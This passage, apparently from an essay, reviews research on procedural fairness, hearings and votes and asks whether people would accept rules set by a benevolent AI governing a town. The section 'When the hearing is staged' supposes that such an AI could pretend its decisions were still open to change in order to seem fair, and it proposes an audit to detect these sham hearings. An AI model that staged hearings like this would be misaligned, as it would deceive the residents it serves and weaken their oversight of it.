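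Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) applied these ideas to everyday dealings with the law. His team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone in 1984, and about half of them again a year later. The interviewers asked how often people broke six ordinary laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported obeying the law more, even after Tyler accounted for their fear of getting caught and their moral views. Among those with recent experience of the police or courts, fair treatment predicted perceived legitimacy better than a favourable result did.

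This suggested that fair treatment makes an authority seem legitimate, which in turn leads people to obey it willingly. Tyler (2015) presents the research that followed as a guide for legal authorities that want public trust. But the Chicago study relies on self-reports and cannot establish causation. Someone who already respects the police may remember a traffic stop as more courteous, and may drive more slowly because of how her parents raised her.

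Field trials can do better by changing how officers behave. In Queensland, Australia, researchers randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to either the usual routine or a fairer one. The usual stop lasted 20 to 30 seconds and involved little more than instructions on how to blow. In the fairer version, officers followed a script: they talked about deaths on the road, asked drivers for their views on police priorities and thanked them for something they had done right, such as wearing a seat belt.

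The script had small effects. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports that it raised satisfaction with the police by 0.18 standard deviations and self-reported compliance by 0.07. A random driver from the scripted stops would be more satisfied than one from the ordinary stops about 55% of the time, and would report more compliance about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. A further analysis, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2013), found that this one short encounter also improved drivers' general view of the police. All of these results come from questionnaires, which only about 13% of drivers returned.

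A Scottish trial modelled on Queensland's backfired. Half of the country's 20 road policing units received a list of points to cover at every stop and a leaflet to hand out (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015, *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*). Drivers' ratings of their treatment improved over the winter in the units that carried on as usual, but not in the units with the new materials. The new stops left drivers less satisfied than the usual ones did, and less inclined to think the officers had treated them fairly. These differences were of borderline statistical significance, and only 6.6% of drivers returned a questionnaire. The trial found no clear effect on general trust in the police or their perceived legitimacy.

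MacQueen and Bradford could not establish the cause, but Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to put drivers at ease. The materials may have made the stops longer or made natural conversations sound scripted. If so, an AI that thanked residents for their input at the end of every ration notice could do worse than one that just answered their questions.

A third trial tested whether training officers in fair treatment changed their conduct and, in turn, crime. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, selected 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They randomly assigned 28 officers either to five days of the training or to standard policing, and randomly assigned each street to one of the two groups. Observers who did not know which officers had been trained rode along on 129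 shifts, and interviewers surveyed residents before and after the trial.

| Measure | Effect of the training |
|---|---|
| Officers' fairness, as observers scored it | +0.39 |
| Officers' disrespect, as observers scored it | –0.51 |
| Residents' belief that police harass people on their street | –0.47 |
| Residents' belief that police use too much force there | –0.34 |
| Residents' rating of how fairly police treat people | +0.10 (not significant) |
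| Perceived legitimacy of police on their street | –0.11 (not significant) |
| Perceived legitimacy of police in the city | +0.11 (not significant) |

*Differences between the trained and standard conditions, in standard deviations (Weisburd and colleagues).*

Trained officers made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower than on the other streets. Making fewer arrests can itself lower recorded crime, and residents' calls to the police did not fall significantly. But the drop in recorded crime was, if anything, larger in Cambridge, where both groups of officers made few arrests, so the difference in arrests probably doesn't explain all of it.

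If fairer policing did reduce crime, it does not seem to have done so by making the police look more legitimate, as Tyler's chain requires. Weisburd and colleagues accept that their results do not support that model. They note that untrained officers still answered emergency calls on the same streets, which may have hidden an effect on legitimacy. Even so, attitudes and behaviour did not change together in these trials. In Queensland, opinions of the police improved but reported compliance barely changed, and in the American cities recorded crime fell but perceived legitimacy did not change. A government that switched to a courteous AI and saw more people obey could not infer that they had come to believe in its right to rule.

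### Getting what one wanted

Being stopped by the police is also a poor model for a decision that binds a whole town. A driver who passes a breath test is delayed for half a minute, while a resident who loses an argument about water may live with the result for years. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 experiments on collective decisions in Sweden, mostly with high-school students. In 18 of them, participants imagined a decision such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, the decision was real. The researchers gave school classes an average of $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and randomly varied how each class decided.

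Getting the preferred result raised people's willingness to accept a decision about twice as much as a better procedure did, even when the procedure was the largest improvement in the study, a direct vote instead of a decision by experts or elected representatives. Whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely made any difference. In a further experiment, 1,001 Swedish adults considered a local ban on begging, a topic of political debate at the time. Their acceptance depended heavily on whether they agreed with the outcome and little on whether a referendum or the council had decided it. In the survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, people who got what they wanted likewise found decisions much more acceptable.

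These results conflict with Tyler's less than they seem to. In all 27 experiments, people who thought the procedure was fair were more willing to accept the decision, as he would expect. But in 25 of them, people also thought the procedure was fairer when they got their way. So when a survey asks only how fair people found a procedure, some of the approval that seems to come from the procedure comes from the result. The procedures themselves, which are what a government can choose between, had much weaker effects than people's opinions of them.

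The experiments provide less evidence about being heard than about who decides. Only two of them varied whether people could have their say, and in one of these a vote followed anyway, so the discussion added little to people's influence. Esaiasson studied listening more directly, in a survey experiment and a case study of politicians' responses to citizens. Citizens were more accepting when politicians listened and explained than when they followed majority opinion. But this depended on citizens believing that the politicians had paid attention, and those who disliked the policy seldom believed it. The people who most need winning over may therefore be the hardest to convince that they were really heard.

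The balance also depends on what people are judging. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argue in *An integrative framework* that the fairness of a result matters more to people's satisfaction with it, while the fairness of the procedure matters more to their opinion of the institution behind it. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow that fair procedures may build trust over time, even if they have little effect on how people respond to any single decision. An AI governing a town would make thousands of decisions, so the long-run effect could matter more, but a one-off experiment cannot measure it.

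Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review of 45 samples also found that procedure matters most when the result is bad. People seldom ask how a decision was made if they did well from it, but after a bad result they want to know whether they were unlucky, mistaken or cheated, and a fair procedure helps rule out cheating.

That reassurance may fail when the loser thinks the result is morally wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleague Elizabeth Mullen studied this in 2000, during the dispute over Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami wanted to keep him in the United States. They surveyed Americans before federal agents seized the boy, soon afterwards, and again once he had returned to Cuba with his father. People's moral convictions about where he belonged predicted how fair they later considered the decision and the way the government reached it, but their earlier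 opinion of the procedure did not. People with strong convictions may therefore judge even a fair hearing unfair if they think it reached the wrong result.

### When an AI's results are good for nearly everyone

The Swedish experiments counted a result as good when it was the one a person wanted, but a benevolent AI aims at results that are good for people, which may not be the ones they want. So even if results matter most, and the AI's results are better than anyone else's, the experiments don't show that people would accept its decisions without hearings.

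A person's welfare and her wishes can differ widely. A resident of the drought town may benefit from a ban on garden hoses, because it keeps her kitchen tap running in August, and still have opposed it. She would count as a loser in the Swedish experiments. She may never learn that the ban helped her, since she cannot see that her tap would have run dry without it. An AI that judged her welfare correctly but misjudged her wishes would get little of the acceptance that a favourable result brings, at least until the benefits became obvious.

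Suppose instead that the AI's decisions give nearly everyone what they want. A hearing would then add little for most residents and would matter mainly to the few who lose. How much it matters to the town as a whole depends on whether the same people keep losing. If each weekly ration disappoints a random 5% of residents, about 93% of the town will lose at least once in a year, so nearly everyone would have some reason to care how the AI treats losers. But if the same 5% lose every week, the other 95% can ignore how the AI treats them, and good average results will hide the fact that the same minority always loses.

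The grower whose trees die could belong to that minority. If she objects only that the AI underestimated her losses, a hearing might correct the mistake or show her that there was none. But if she believes that letting the old orchards die is wrong, Skitka's work suggests that no hearing will lead her to accept it, though the AI may still owe her one.

### A hearing before a machine

In Lind and Tyler's explanation, a judge's attention shows a defendant his standing in their community because the judge belongs to it and speaks for it. An AI belongs to no community, so it is unclear what its attention would show. The Nation (2026) makes the related objection that robot judges only compute and so cannot give people the feeling that someone has heard their argument.

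In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in which people judged the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI. All else equal, people thought the proceedings before a human were fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI offered a hearing and a decision they could understand, and in some circumstances people thought a robot court was no less fair than a human one. Human judges' advantage came more from people expecting their decisions to be accurate and thorough than from any distinctively human quality.

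That favours a capable AI, which would be accurate and thorough. But if a hearing makes human judges seem fairer too, an AI that offers one may only seem as fair as a human who doesn't. The participants were also judging the fairness of someone else's hearing, and it is easier to call a robot's hearing fair before it has rejected your own claim.

People may also care more about whether an authority is biased than about whether it is an outsider. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, argue that expected bias is central to how people react to authorities from another group. On that view, an AI that belongs to no faction could have an advantage over a council dominated by the growers' rivals. But if residents think the AI answers to a company or a party, their suspicion of that company or party would extend to the AI.

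An experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real hearing because its participants did talk to an AI. The researchers studied losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. They asked 181 Americans, recruited online, to vote on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. They then told every participant that all three decisions had gone against them.

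About half of the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes talking aloud to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on these issues. Separately, about half saw a map of the participants before they learned each result. An AI had read the interviews and placed each speaker on the map by how strongly it expected them to support the proposal. Viewers then explored the stories of three people with different views, partly in their own recorded voices.

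The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but it did not significantly increase their trust in the process or their willingness to abide by the decisions. The map raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decisions were made by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decisions was smaller, at 0.34, and less certain. Some viewers said the map had changed their minds, but it had no clear effect on average support for the policies. The map therefore seems to have made losing easier to accept mainly by some means other than persuasion.

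The map had large effects partly because the other participants received so little. They voted and then read that the majority had gone the other way, and one complained that this gave her "nothing to go on". Almost any explanation might have helped. Losing was also easier to accept because nobody's wages depended on the result.

For people who had done the interview, the map raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more invested, so losing annoyed them more. People who speak up without changing the result can end up more resentful than if they had never spoken, which psychologists call the frustration effect. One participant who did the interview without seeing the map said she assumed someone had listened when a vote went her way, and didn't feel heard when it failed. The losers in the Swedish experiments reasoned much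 the same way.

It is also unclear who people felt heard by. Participants had agreed to let others listen to their recordings, so they may have seen the AI interviewer more as a way to reach other people than as a judge of what they said. Some wondered whether anyone had looked at their profile. Participants were happy for AI to collect and summarise views, but not to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using AI to share residents' views with one another than for having it listen to them and then decide.

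### When the hearing is staged

The researchers also fixed every result in that experiment in advance. To make everyone lose, they chose which profiles each person saw, so that the crowd seemed to favor the other side. The stories were real, but no one's vote affected the result. One participant who never saw the map suspected, more or less correctly, that the process was rigged. Participants who saw the map trusted the process more, although they had no more influence over it.

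Human oversight can also reassure people when the human does very little. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human made the final decision on an algorithm's recommendation, participants considered the procedure as fair as one with no algorithm, even if the human barely checked the recommendation. This only partly reassured Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Participants were rating fairness, and people may still feel a loss of control, as they did in the British experiment in which an AI only scored the risk of granting bail.

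A benevolent AI that aimed only at acceptance, or only at contentment, would have a reason to pretend that residents could still change its decisions. Suppose it has worked out next week's ration and is almost certain that nothing residents say will change it. It could tell them so and listen anyway, as the experimenter did with the students who spoke too late to affect the decision, or it could pretend to be undecided. The students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairer, so pretending would probably please residents more, at least until somebody found out.

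Residents could not detect this just by counting how often hearings change the ration, because an AI that already knows almost everything relevant would rarely need to change its plan, even if it listened sincerely. A better test is whether it would change the plan if someone told it something new that mattered, such as that a well it had counted on was contaminated. Auditors could test this on a copy of the system by submitting some complaints with new, relevant facts and some without. If neither kind ever changed the ration, the hearings would be a sham, even if residents enjoyed them.

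## Whether a rule works better when people chose it

A hearing lets people speak, but a vote also gives them some power over the result. Economists have tested whether having that power changes how people behave afterwards. The *dividend of democracy* is the extra cooperation a rule produces when people choose it rather than having it imposed on them. If the dividend is large, the drought town might save less water under an ideal water rule imposed by an AI than under the same rule chosen by vote.

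Comparing towns that voted for a rule with towns that had it imposed cannot show whether voting makes the rule work better. A town that votes to fine people for wasting water probably has more residents who were already careful with water, so it would waste less under the fine even if voting had no effect. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to avoid this problem.

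### A fine that works only if people trust each other

The 276 participants, all students at Brown University, played in groups of four. In each round, a computer paired each student with another member of the group, and both chose whether to cooperate or defect.

| Your choice | Your partner's choice | Your points without the fine | Your points with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
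| Cooperate | Defect | 10 | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 60 | 48 |
| Defect | Defect | 40 | 40 |

*Points per round, from Dal Bó and colleagues.*

Without the fine, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 10 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 30 more if the partner defects, so a selfish player always defects. Yet both players earn more if they both cooperate (50 points each) than if they both defect (40 each).

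The fine takes 12 points from anyone who defects while their partner cooperates. Cooperating now earns 2 points more than defecting if the partner cooperates, but still earns 30 points less if the partner defects.

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *p*. Cooperating then earns 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) points on average, or 10 + 40*p*. Defecting earns 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*), or 40 + 8*p*. Cooperating earns more only if 32*p* is greater than 30, which means *p* must be above about 94%. Even with the fine, a selfish player who is 90% sure her partner will cooperate should still defect.

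### Votes that a computer could override

The students first played ten rounds without the fine, and cooperation fell from 32% to 7%. They then voted on whether to introduce the fine for ten more rounds. The computer decided at random whether to count each group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. If it ignored them, it imposed or withheld the fine at random. Students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted for it.

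The researchers therefore knew how every student had voted, even when the computer ignored the vote. They could compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group had chosen it. This kept differences between supporters and opponents of the fine from skewing the comparison.

| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
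| Voted against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

*Share of students who cooperated in the first round after the vote, from Dal Bó and colleagues.*

The gap in the bottom row partly reflects selection, since supporters made up 76% of the students in groups that chose the fine and only 52% in groups that had it imposed. Among supporters alone, cooperation was still 24 percentage points higher when the group had chosen the fine, but among opponents there was no difference in that round. Opponents cooperated more for a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but the difference faded.

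Dal Bó and colleagues say the fine raised cooperation 40% more when students chose it. Compared with similar voters who played without the fine, students cooperated 50 percentage points more when their group chose it and 36 more when the computer imposed it. That calculation uses the mix of voters in groups that adopted the fine, which were fairly keen on it to begin with. With the mix in the whole sample, where only 53% supported the fine, their figures imply an advantage of about 20%.

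Groups that can choose a helpful rule can also reject it. Of the 38 groups whose votes counted, 20 went without the fine, and cooperation in them stayed low. In the first round after the vote, 43% of students in all 38 groups together cooperated, compared with 50% in the groups where the computer imposed the fine. Over all ten remaining rounds, cooperation averaged about 37% in the groups whose votes counted and 33% in the groups with an imposed fine. Letting groups decide worked about as well as imposing the fine, because the extra cooperation in groups that voted for it roughly made up for the low cooperation in groups that went without it.

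### What a random computer leaves untested

The computer imposed the fine at random, so students had no reason to think it had done so for their benefit. They would have learned more from a benevolent expert's decision. If they trusted the expert, and expected their partners to do so too, they might have become confident enough to cooperate. An imposed fine could then have worked as well as a chosen one.

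A rule imposed by an expert could also have worked worse than one imposed by chance. Few people resent a coin toss, but they may resent an expert who considers their votes and then overrules them. Reactance theory predicts more resistance when people sense that someone intends to influence them. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger, so its 40% figure is a poor estimate of how much less effective a competent and benevolent AI's rules would be if it imposed them.

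The design may also exaggerate the dividend because students with an imposed fine had just voted and then learned that the computer had ignored them, which might be more annoying than never having a vote. *The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) raises this concern and offers a way to avoid it. Researchers can let some groups vote and give others no vote. They then average the behaviour of supporters and opponents in the voting groups, weighting each by its share of all voters rather than its share in the groups that adopted the rule. This corrects for selection without overriding anyone's vote.

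### Three ways a vote could help

Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, describe three reasons why voting for a rule might go together with more cooperation. Suppose the drought town votes to fine lawn watering, but the fine is too small to deter a selfish household.

- *Selection*: towns with more considerate residents are more likely to adopt the fine, and those residents would have saved water anyway.
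- *Signalling*: the result shows residents that many of their neighbours want to save water, which reassures those who will do their part only if others do.
- *Motivation*: residents feel more obliged to follow a rule they helped to make.

Holding a vote would not help an AI through selection, because selection concerns who lives in the town, not how voting affects them. The AI might get some of the signalling effect by publishing a survey of support for the fine, although a vote that can impose a real fine is more convincing. The motivation effect would be hardest to replace, because residents would have to take part in making the rule.

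Dal Bó and colleagues tested signalling in further sessions with 148 students. They told some groups with an imposed fine that at least two of their four members had voted for it, which students in groups that chose the fine could infer for themselves. Among supporters who knew this, 62.5% cooperated, well below the 82% in groups that had chosen the fine. The researchers attribute only about a fifth of the extra cooperation in groups that chose the fine to this information. But the two sets of sessions were about three years apart, so the students may have differed in other ways.

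The remaining effect may come from a feeling of obligation, but making a decision together may also help people expect the same behaviour of one another. In this game, cooperating makes sense only for people who are very sure their partners will cooperate too.

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei's own experiment supports that explanation. Participants added up sets of five two-digit numbers for fixed pay. Some groups then voted on whether to switch to payment per correct answer, while a computer decided for the others. Each person's earnings depended only on their own work. Choosing the new scheme made no difference to how many correct answers people gave.

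Voting therefore does not seem to make people try harder at everything. It may matter more for a rule that depends on mutual trust, such as a limit on lawn watering, than for one that pays each grower to install better pipes. But the experiment paid people to add up numbers, which gave them no chance to act for the common good, so it does not rule out that voting strengthens people's motivation to help others.

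### A dividend that often fails to appear

Markussen and Tyran conclude that the dividend of democracy is not established well enough for researchers to take it for granted. Their review lists two dozen papers with positive effects and 16 with mixed, null or partly negative results. Many of the positive results are also hard to interpret because the experiments did not separate the effect of voting from selection or signalling.

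Some of the variation depends on the conditions in which people vote. In one experiment in the review, voting increased contributions to a shared fund only when participants could also talk and make non-binding promises. Another experiment found a much larger benefit from voting in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, because a vote reveals less about each partner in a larger group. Hardly any research has tested whether the benefit persists among thousands of voters, as there would be in a town governed by an AI.

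Culture may matter too. In Switzerland, Tyran and Feld found that a fine too small to deter selfish people worked much better when participants had voted for it. When Vollan and colleagues repeated the experiment in China, people cooperated more when the rule was imposed. But the benefit of choosing has also appeared outside the West. In an experiment in Uganda, elected leaders secured more cooperation than randomly appointed ones. Markussen and Tyran suggest that experience of a well-functioning democracy may be part of what makes a vote seem legitimate. If so, the benefit depends partly on how people have been governed, and people who grew up under a capable AI might not show it.

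Voting on a rule can also make people who lose the vote less cooperative. In an experiment by Gallier (2020), participants voted on a small penalty for people who did not contribute to a shared fund. According to a review by Markussen and Tyran, having the vote raised contributions among supporters but lowered them equally among opponents whom the majority overruled, so there was no clear benefit overall. Accounts of this experiment differ on which voters responded, but the review cites other studies in which outvoted minorities cooperated less.

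A resident who loses a vote has been overruled by neighbours who knew what she wanted, which isn't the case when an impartial AI imposes the same rule. Where the same minority loses every vote, imposing the rule might cause less resentment than choosing it democratically, although neither would give that minority any real control.

### Electing the one who decides

Most public rules come from representatives, not direct votes. Between 2016 and 2019, an experiment with 280 participants at Hamburg University tested whether the dividend extends to representatives' rules. It used a game like the one at Brown, but each group's leader decided whether to change the payoffs so that cooperation could be worthwhile. Some groups elected their leader and others got one by lottery. A computer overrode half of the leaders at random, and everyone learned what the leader had wanted.

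When an elected leader made the change, cooperation in the next round was 17 percentage points higher than when the computer made it. When a randomly appointed leader made it, the difference was half a point. The elected leaders had cooperated in an average of 2.5 of the first ten rounds, compared with 3.5 for everyone else, so the election itself seems to have changed how the others responded.

The experiment's estimate of the full dividend under elected leaders, 47 percentage points, is misleading. Much of it comes from only six groups, in which the elected leader refused the change and cooperation was unusually low. An alternative calculation gave a smaller dividend of borderline statistical significance.

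The result still suggests that the dividend can appear without people voting on every rule. A town that elected an AI might respond better to its rules than a town that had the same AI imposed on it. However, the leaders in Hamburg were fellow players who had to live with their own decisions, and many people in the Global Dialogues survey objected to AI making decisions because it is not affected by them.

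Elections can also improve leaders. *Political Accountability and Democratic Institutions* describes an experiment in which leaders behaved better when elected than when picked at random, even after accounting for differences in who wins elections. But the elected leaders in Hamburg were no more cooperative than the random ones. A benevolent AI needs no such improvement, so an election could help it only by changing how people respond to it.

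### Village votes in Indonesia and Afghanistan

In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) ran a test with more at stake, in 49 real Indonesian villages that were applying for money to build roads, irrigation and other infrastructure. Each village proposed one general project and one chosen by women. Olken randomly assigned some villages to choose their projects at meetings, where typically only a small part of the population came, mostly officials, neighbourhood heads and representatives of village groups. In the other villages, all adults could vote on the general project and all women on the women's project. All the villages drew up their lists of options in the same way.

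Voting made no difference to the type of general project villages chose. But villagers who could vote were much more satisfied with the project, thought the choice was fairer and were more willing to contribute labour or materials. These differences remained after Olken accounted for the project's characteristics and whether it matched what each person wanted.

In the Swedish experiments on collective decisions, getting the preferred result mattered about twice as much as having a direct vote. In the villages Olken studied, voting mattered a great deal even though it hardly changed the result. The alternative to a vote there was a small meeting that villagers might suspect of serving the local elite. Some of their satisfaction may have been relief at avoiding such a meeting, and an AI they trusted to be impartial might provide the same relief without a vote. Olken also measured what villagers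 said they would contribute, which may be more than they would actually give.

Voting moved the women's projects to poorer parts of the village, but it also brought the types of project closer to what the village elite wanted. Olken suggests that elites may have had more influence over the proposals in poorer areas, and that the vote did not change how those areas drew them up. An AI that wrote every option on the ballot could have similar influence, even if people voted freely.

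The Indonesian results may not hold elsewhere. Markussen and Tyran list Beath, Christia and Enikolopov's (2017) field experiment on direct democracy in Afghanistan among the studies with mixed or statistically insignificant effects.

### When voting costs something

Voting takes time and attention, and people may leave it to others. Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026), in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, tested this with 76 groups of five people over 25 rounds. Each round, everyone received 10 units of money and decided how much to put into a common fund, which the researchers doubled. In some groups the fund was always shared equally. In the others, members voted on whether to share it equally, give it to those who had contributed at least the average, or to those who had contributed no more than the average. Voting was free in some of these groups and cost 1 or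 3 units in others.

| | Average contribution (out of 10) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no vote | 3.9 | – |
| Free vote | 7.0 | 2% |
| Vote costing 1 unit | 6.4 | 27% |
| Vote costing 3 units | 5.1 | 40% |

*From Salahshour and colleagues.*

People who kept voting mostly continued to reward contributors. But when a vote cost 3 units, abstainers received about 1.8 units more from the fund, after voting costs, than voters in the same group and round. The abstainers benefited from a good rule while others paid to maintain it, which Salahshour and colleagues call democratic free riding. Abstention rose over time.

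Only the voting groups could reward contributors, so their higher contributions are not evidence of a dividend of democracy. To measure one, the researchers would have had to impose the same reward on some groups. The experiment does show that self-government can weaken even when it is working well. If the drought town had to vote on each week's ration, many residents would probably stop voting. An AI could make voting easier by explaining the options, or residents could vote only on the general rules and let the AI set each week's ration.

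### An AI that writes the rule and people who choose it

An AI could write a rule without also choosing whether it is adopted. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI to design a rule that people would vote for. In the game, four players received different amounts of money and decided how much to put into a fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" divided it among them. The AI learned by trying rules on simulated players that imitated how real people had played and voted.

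New players then tried the AI's rule and a rival, and voted on which to use in a final round for real money. The AI's rule won 66% of votes against equal shares and 61% against returning money in proportion to what each player put in. It won 54.5% against its closest rival, which paid people according to the share of their own money they had contributed. The AI's rule was similar but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of what they had. It also won 63% of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they received.

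The researchers trained another AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player then stopped contributing, which left less to share. 57% of real players preferred the original AI's rule, so the original AI had not won simply by favouring the majority.

Players knew the referees only as "A" and "B", so they judged the rules by how they worked. The experiment shows that an AI can write a rule that people prefer, but not whether they would still prefer it if they knew an AI had written it, or accept it if an AI imposed it. Koster and colleagues reject the idea that their results support "AI government", and say that elected representatives should remain in charge of implementing policies.

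A later experiment removed the vote from the AI's goal. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an AI to maximise the total money that four players took home from a shared pool, which would run out unless they paid enough back. In its first test with real players, they earned about 150% more under the AI than under the best of three hand-designed rules. The AI stopped giving money to players who gave nothing back, but usually only for a few rounds, and shared more equally when the pool was full.

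The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. Players earned somewhat less in total under the rule than under a retrained version of the AI, but they thought the rule was fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. This could be because they understood it, since the researchers explained how it worked, or because it left them with more equal earnings. An AI that only maximised total earnings would have chosen the less popular option. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also turns an AI's strategy into simpler rules, but it uses only simulated players, so it can't show what real people would accept.

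In the drought town, an AI could draft several rationing rules, explain what each would do and let residents choose. The town would still benefit from much of the AI's skill, and residents might follow the rule better because they had voted on it. But the town would lose some water if they picked a worse rule, as the 20 groups at Brown did when they turned down the fine.

A new version of the vote-override experiment could measure what the town would lose if the AI imposed its rule instead of putting it to a vote. Researchers would first show participants an AI repeatedly picking rules that raised everyone's earnings. The AI would then propose a new rule, and every group would vote on it. The vote would decide in a randomly chosen half of the groups, and the AI would impose its proposal in the rest. If supporters and opponents of the rule each cooperated just as much when a proven AI imposed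 it as when their group chose it, the extra cooperation under chosen rules at Brown may have had more to do with the alternative being a random computer than with the loss of a vote.

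## Well-meant reforms imposed from above

In the experiments on chosen and imposed rules, a computer imposed a small fine on students for less than an hour. Historians have studied rulers who mostly meant well and changed how millions of people farmed, worshipped or cared for their children. People fought back in all five cases below. To learn anything about benevolent AI governance from these cases, we have to distinguish resistance to bad plans from resistance to good ones.

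| Reform | What the rulers wanted | How they enforced it | How the conflict ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph II's reforms, Habsburg lands, 1780–1790 | Freer peasants, religious toleration, efficient government | Decrees, then troops | Joseph and his successor withdrew many of the reforms |
| Villagisation, Tanzania, 1973–1976 | Schools, clinics and shared farming | Forced removals | Most people moved, but communal farming collapsed |
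| Potato orders, Russia, 1834–1840s | Protection against famine | Floggings, conscription, troops | Troops crushed the riots, and blight later ended the campaign |
| Smallpox vaccination, England, 1853–1907 | Fewer deaths from smallpox | Repeated fines, prison | Parliament let objectors opt out |
| Smallpox vaccination, Rio de Janeiro, 1904 | Fewer deaths from smallpox | A planned ban on work, school and marriage without a certificate | The government crushed the revolt and suspended compulsion |

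### An emperor who freed serfs and angered nearly everyone

Joseph II ruled the Habsburg lands alone from 1780 until his death in 1790. In the autumn of 1781 he allowed Protestants and Orthodox Christians to worship in private, and let serfs marry, learn a trade and move away without their lord's permission. He later closed hundreds of monasteries, made German the language of administration in Hungary and tried to abolish the unpaid labour that peasants owed their lords.

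Peasants and religious minorities gained from many of these reforms, but nobles lost labour and tax privileges, and monks lost their homes. Much of the opposition therefore came from people who understood the reforms and knew they would lose from them.

Joseph also offended people who had little money at stake. In 1784 he ordered his subjects to bury their dead in sacks and reuse the coffins, partly to save wood. He had overlooked what a funeral means to a family, and the outcry was so great that he gave way within months.

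The worst fighting was in the Austrian Netherlands, now mostly Belgium, where Joseph abolished courts and councils protected by an old charter that allowed subjects to disobey a ruler who broke it. On 27 October 1789, about 2,000 rebels defeated a larger Austrian force at Turnhout. The rebels had 87 killed or wounded, and the Austrians had 108 killed. The rebels had agreed that Joseph had no right to rule as he did, but after founding an independent state in January 1790, they quarrelled over what a better government would do. Conservatives wanted their old privileges back, while their rivals, the Vonckists, wanted more democracy.

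Austrian troops retook the territory in December 1790, after Joseph's death. In his last weeks he had cancelled most of his reforms in Hungary, though he kept religious toleration and the serfs' new personal freedoms. His brother Leopold II restored the unpaid labour, which lasted until 1848.

### Five million people moved into villages

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, came closer than most rulers to being benevolent. Spalding (1996), in *The Tanzanian peasant and Ujamaa*, describes him as revered for his integrity and his devotion to his people. Many rural Tanzanians lived in scattered homesteads, far from any school or clinic. Nyerere wanted them to move into villages where the state could provide both, and where they would farm together in the spirit of *ujamaa*, or familyhood.

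The programme was voluntary when it began in 1967 and became compulsory in 1973, as Lal (2012) recounts in *Self-Reliance and the State*. By then only about two million people had joined. Nyerere had once written that education and leadership were the only way to get people to develop themselves, but he was disappointed by their reluctance, which he blamed on stubbornness and ignorance, according to Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy*. In November 1973 he ordered people to live in villages. Officials moved at least five million people over the next three years, and in some places burned houses so that their owners could not return.

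According to a book by the political scientist Leander Schneider, which Good Authority discusses, people lost houses and farmland, the moves disrupted planting and contributed to a food crisis, and crowding exhausted the soil. Drought struck in the same years, so historians cannot blame the policy for the whole food crisis. Many families did end up closer to a school or clinic.

Open violence was rare. In the best-known case, on Christmas Day 1971, before the national order, a farmer in Iringa shot dead the regional commissioner, Wilbert Klerruu, who had been pushing farmers there into communal villages. Most people resisted quietly by neglecting the communal plots or gradually returning to their old land. By the late 1970s the policy had collapsed.

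### Knowledge that does not fit on a map

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the American political scientist James Scott, tries to explain why so many grand schemes to improve people's lives fail, and uses Tanzania as one of its main examples. Scott starts from the fact that governments have to simplify. A tax collector cannot work with many different local customs about who may use which field, so officials replace them with standard plots, fixed surnames and maps. Scott calls this making a society *legible*.

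Simplifying is often useful, but Scott argues that it leads to disaster when planners have an exaggerated faith in science and order (which he calls high modernism), the state is willing to use force, and society is too weak to push back. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) sums this up as a toxic combination of arrogance about knowledge and authoritarian power, which Scott also finds in Soviet collectivisation and in Brasília, Brazil's planned capital.

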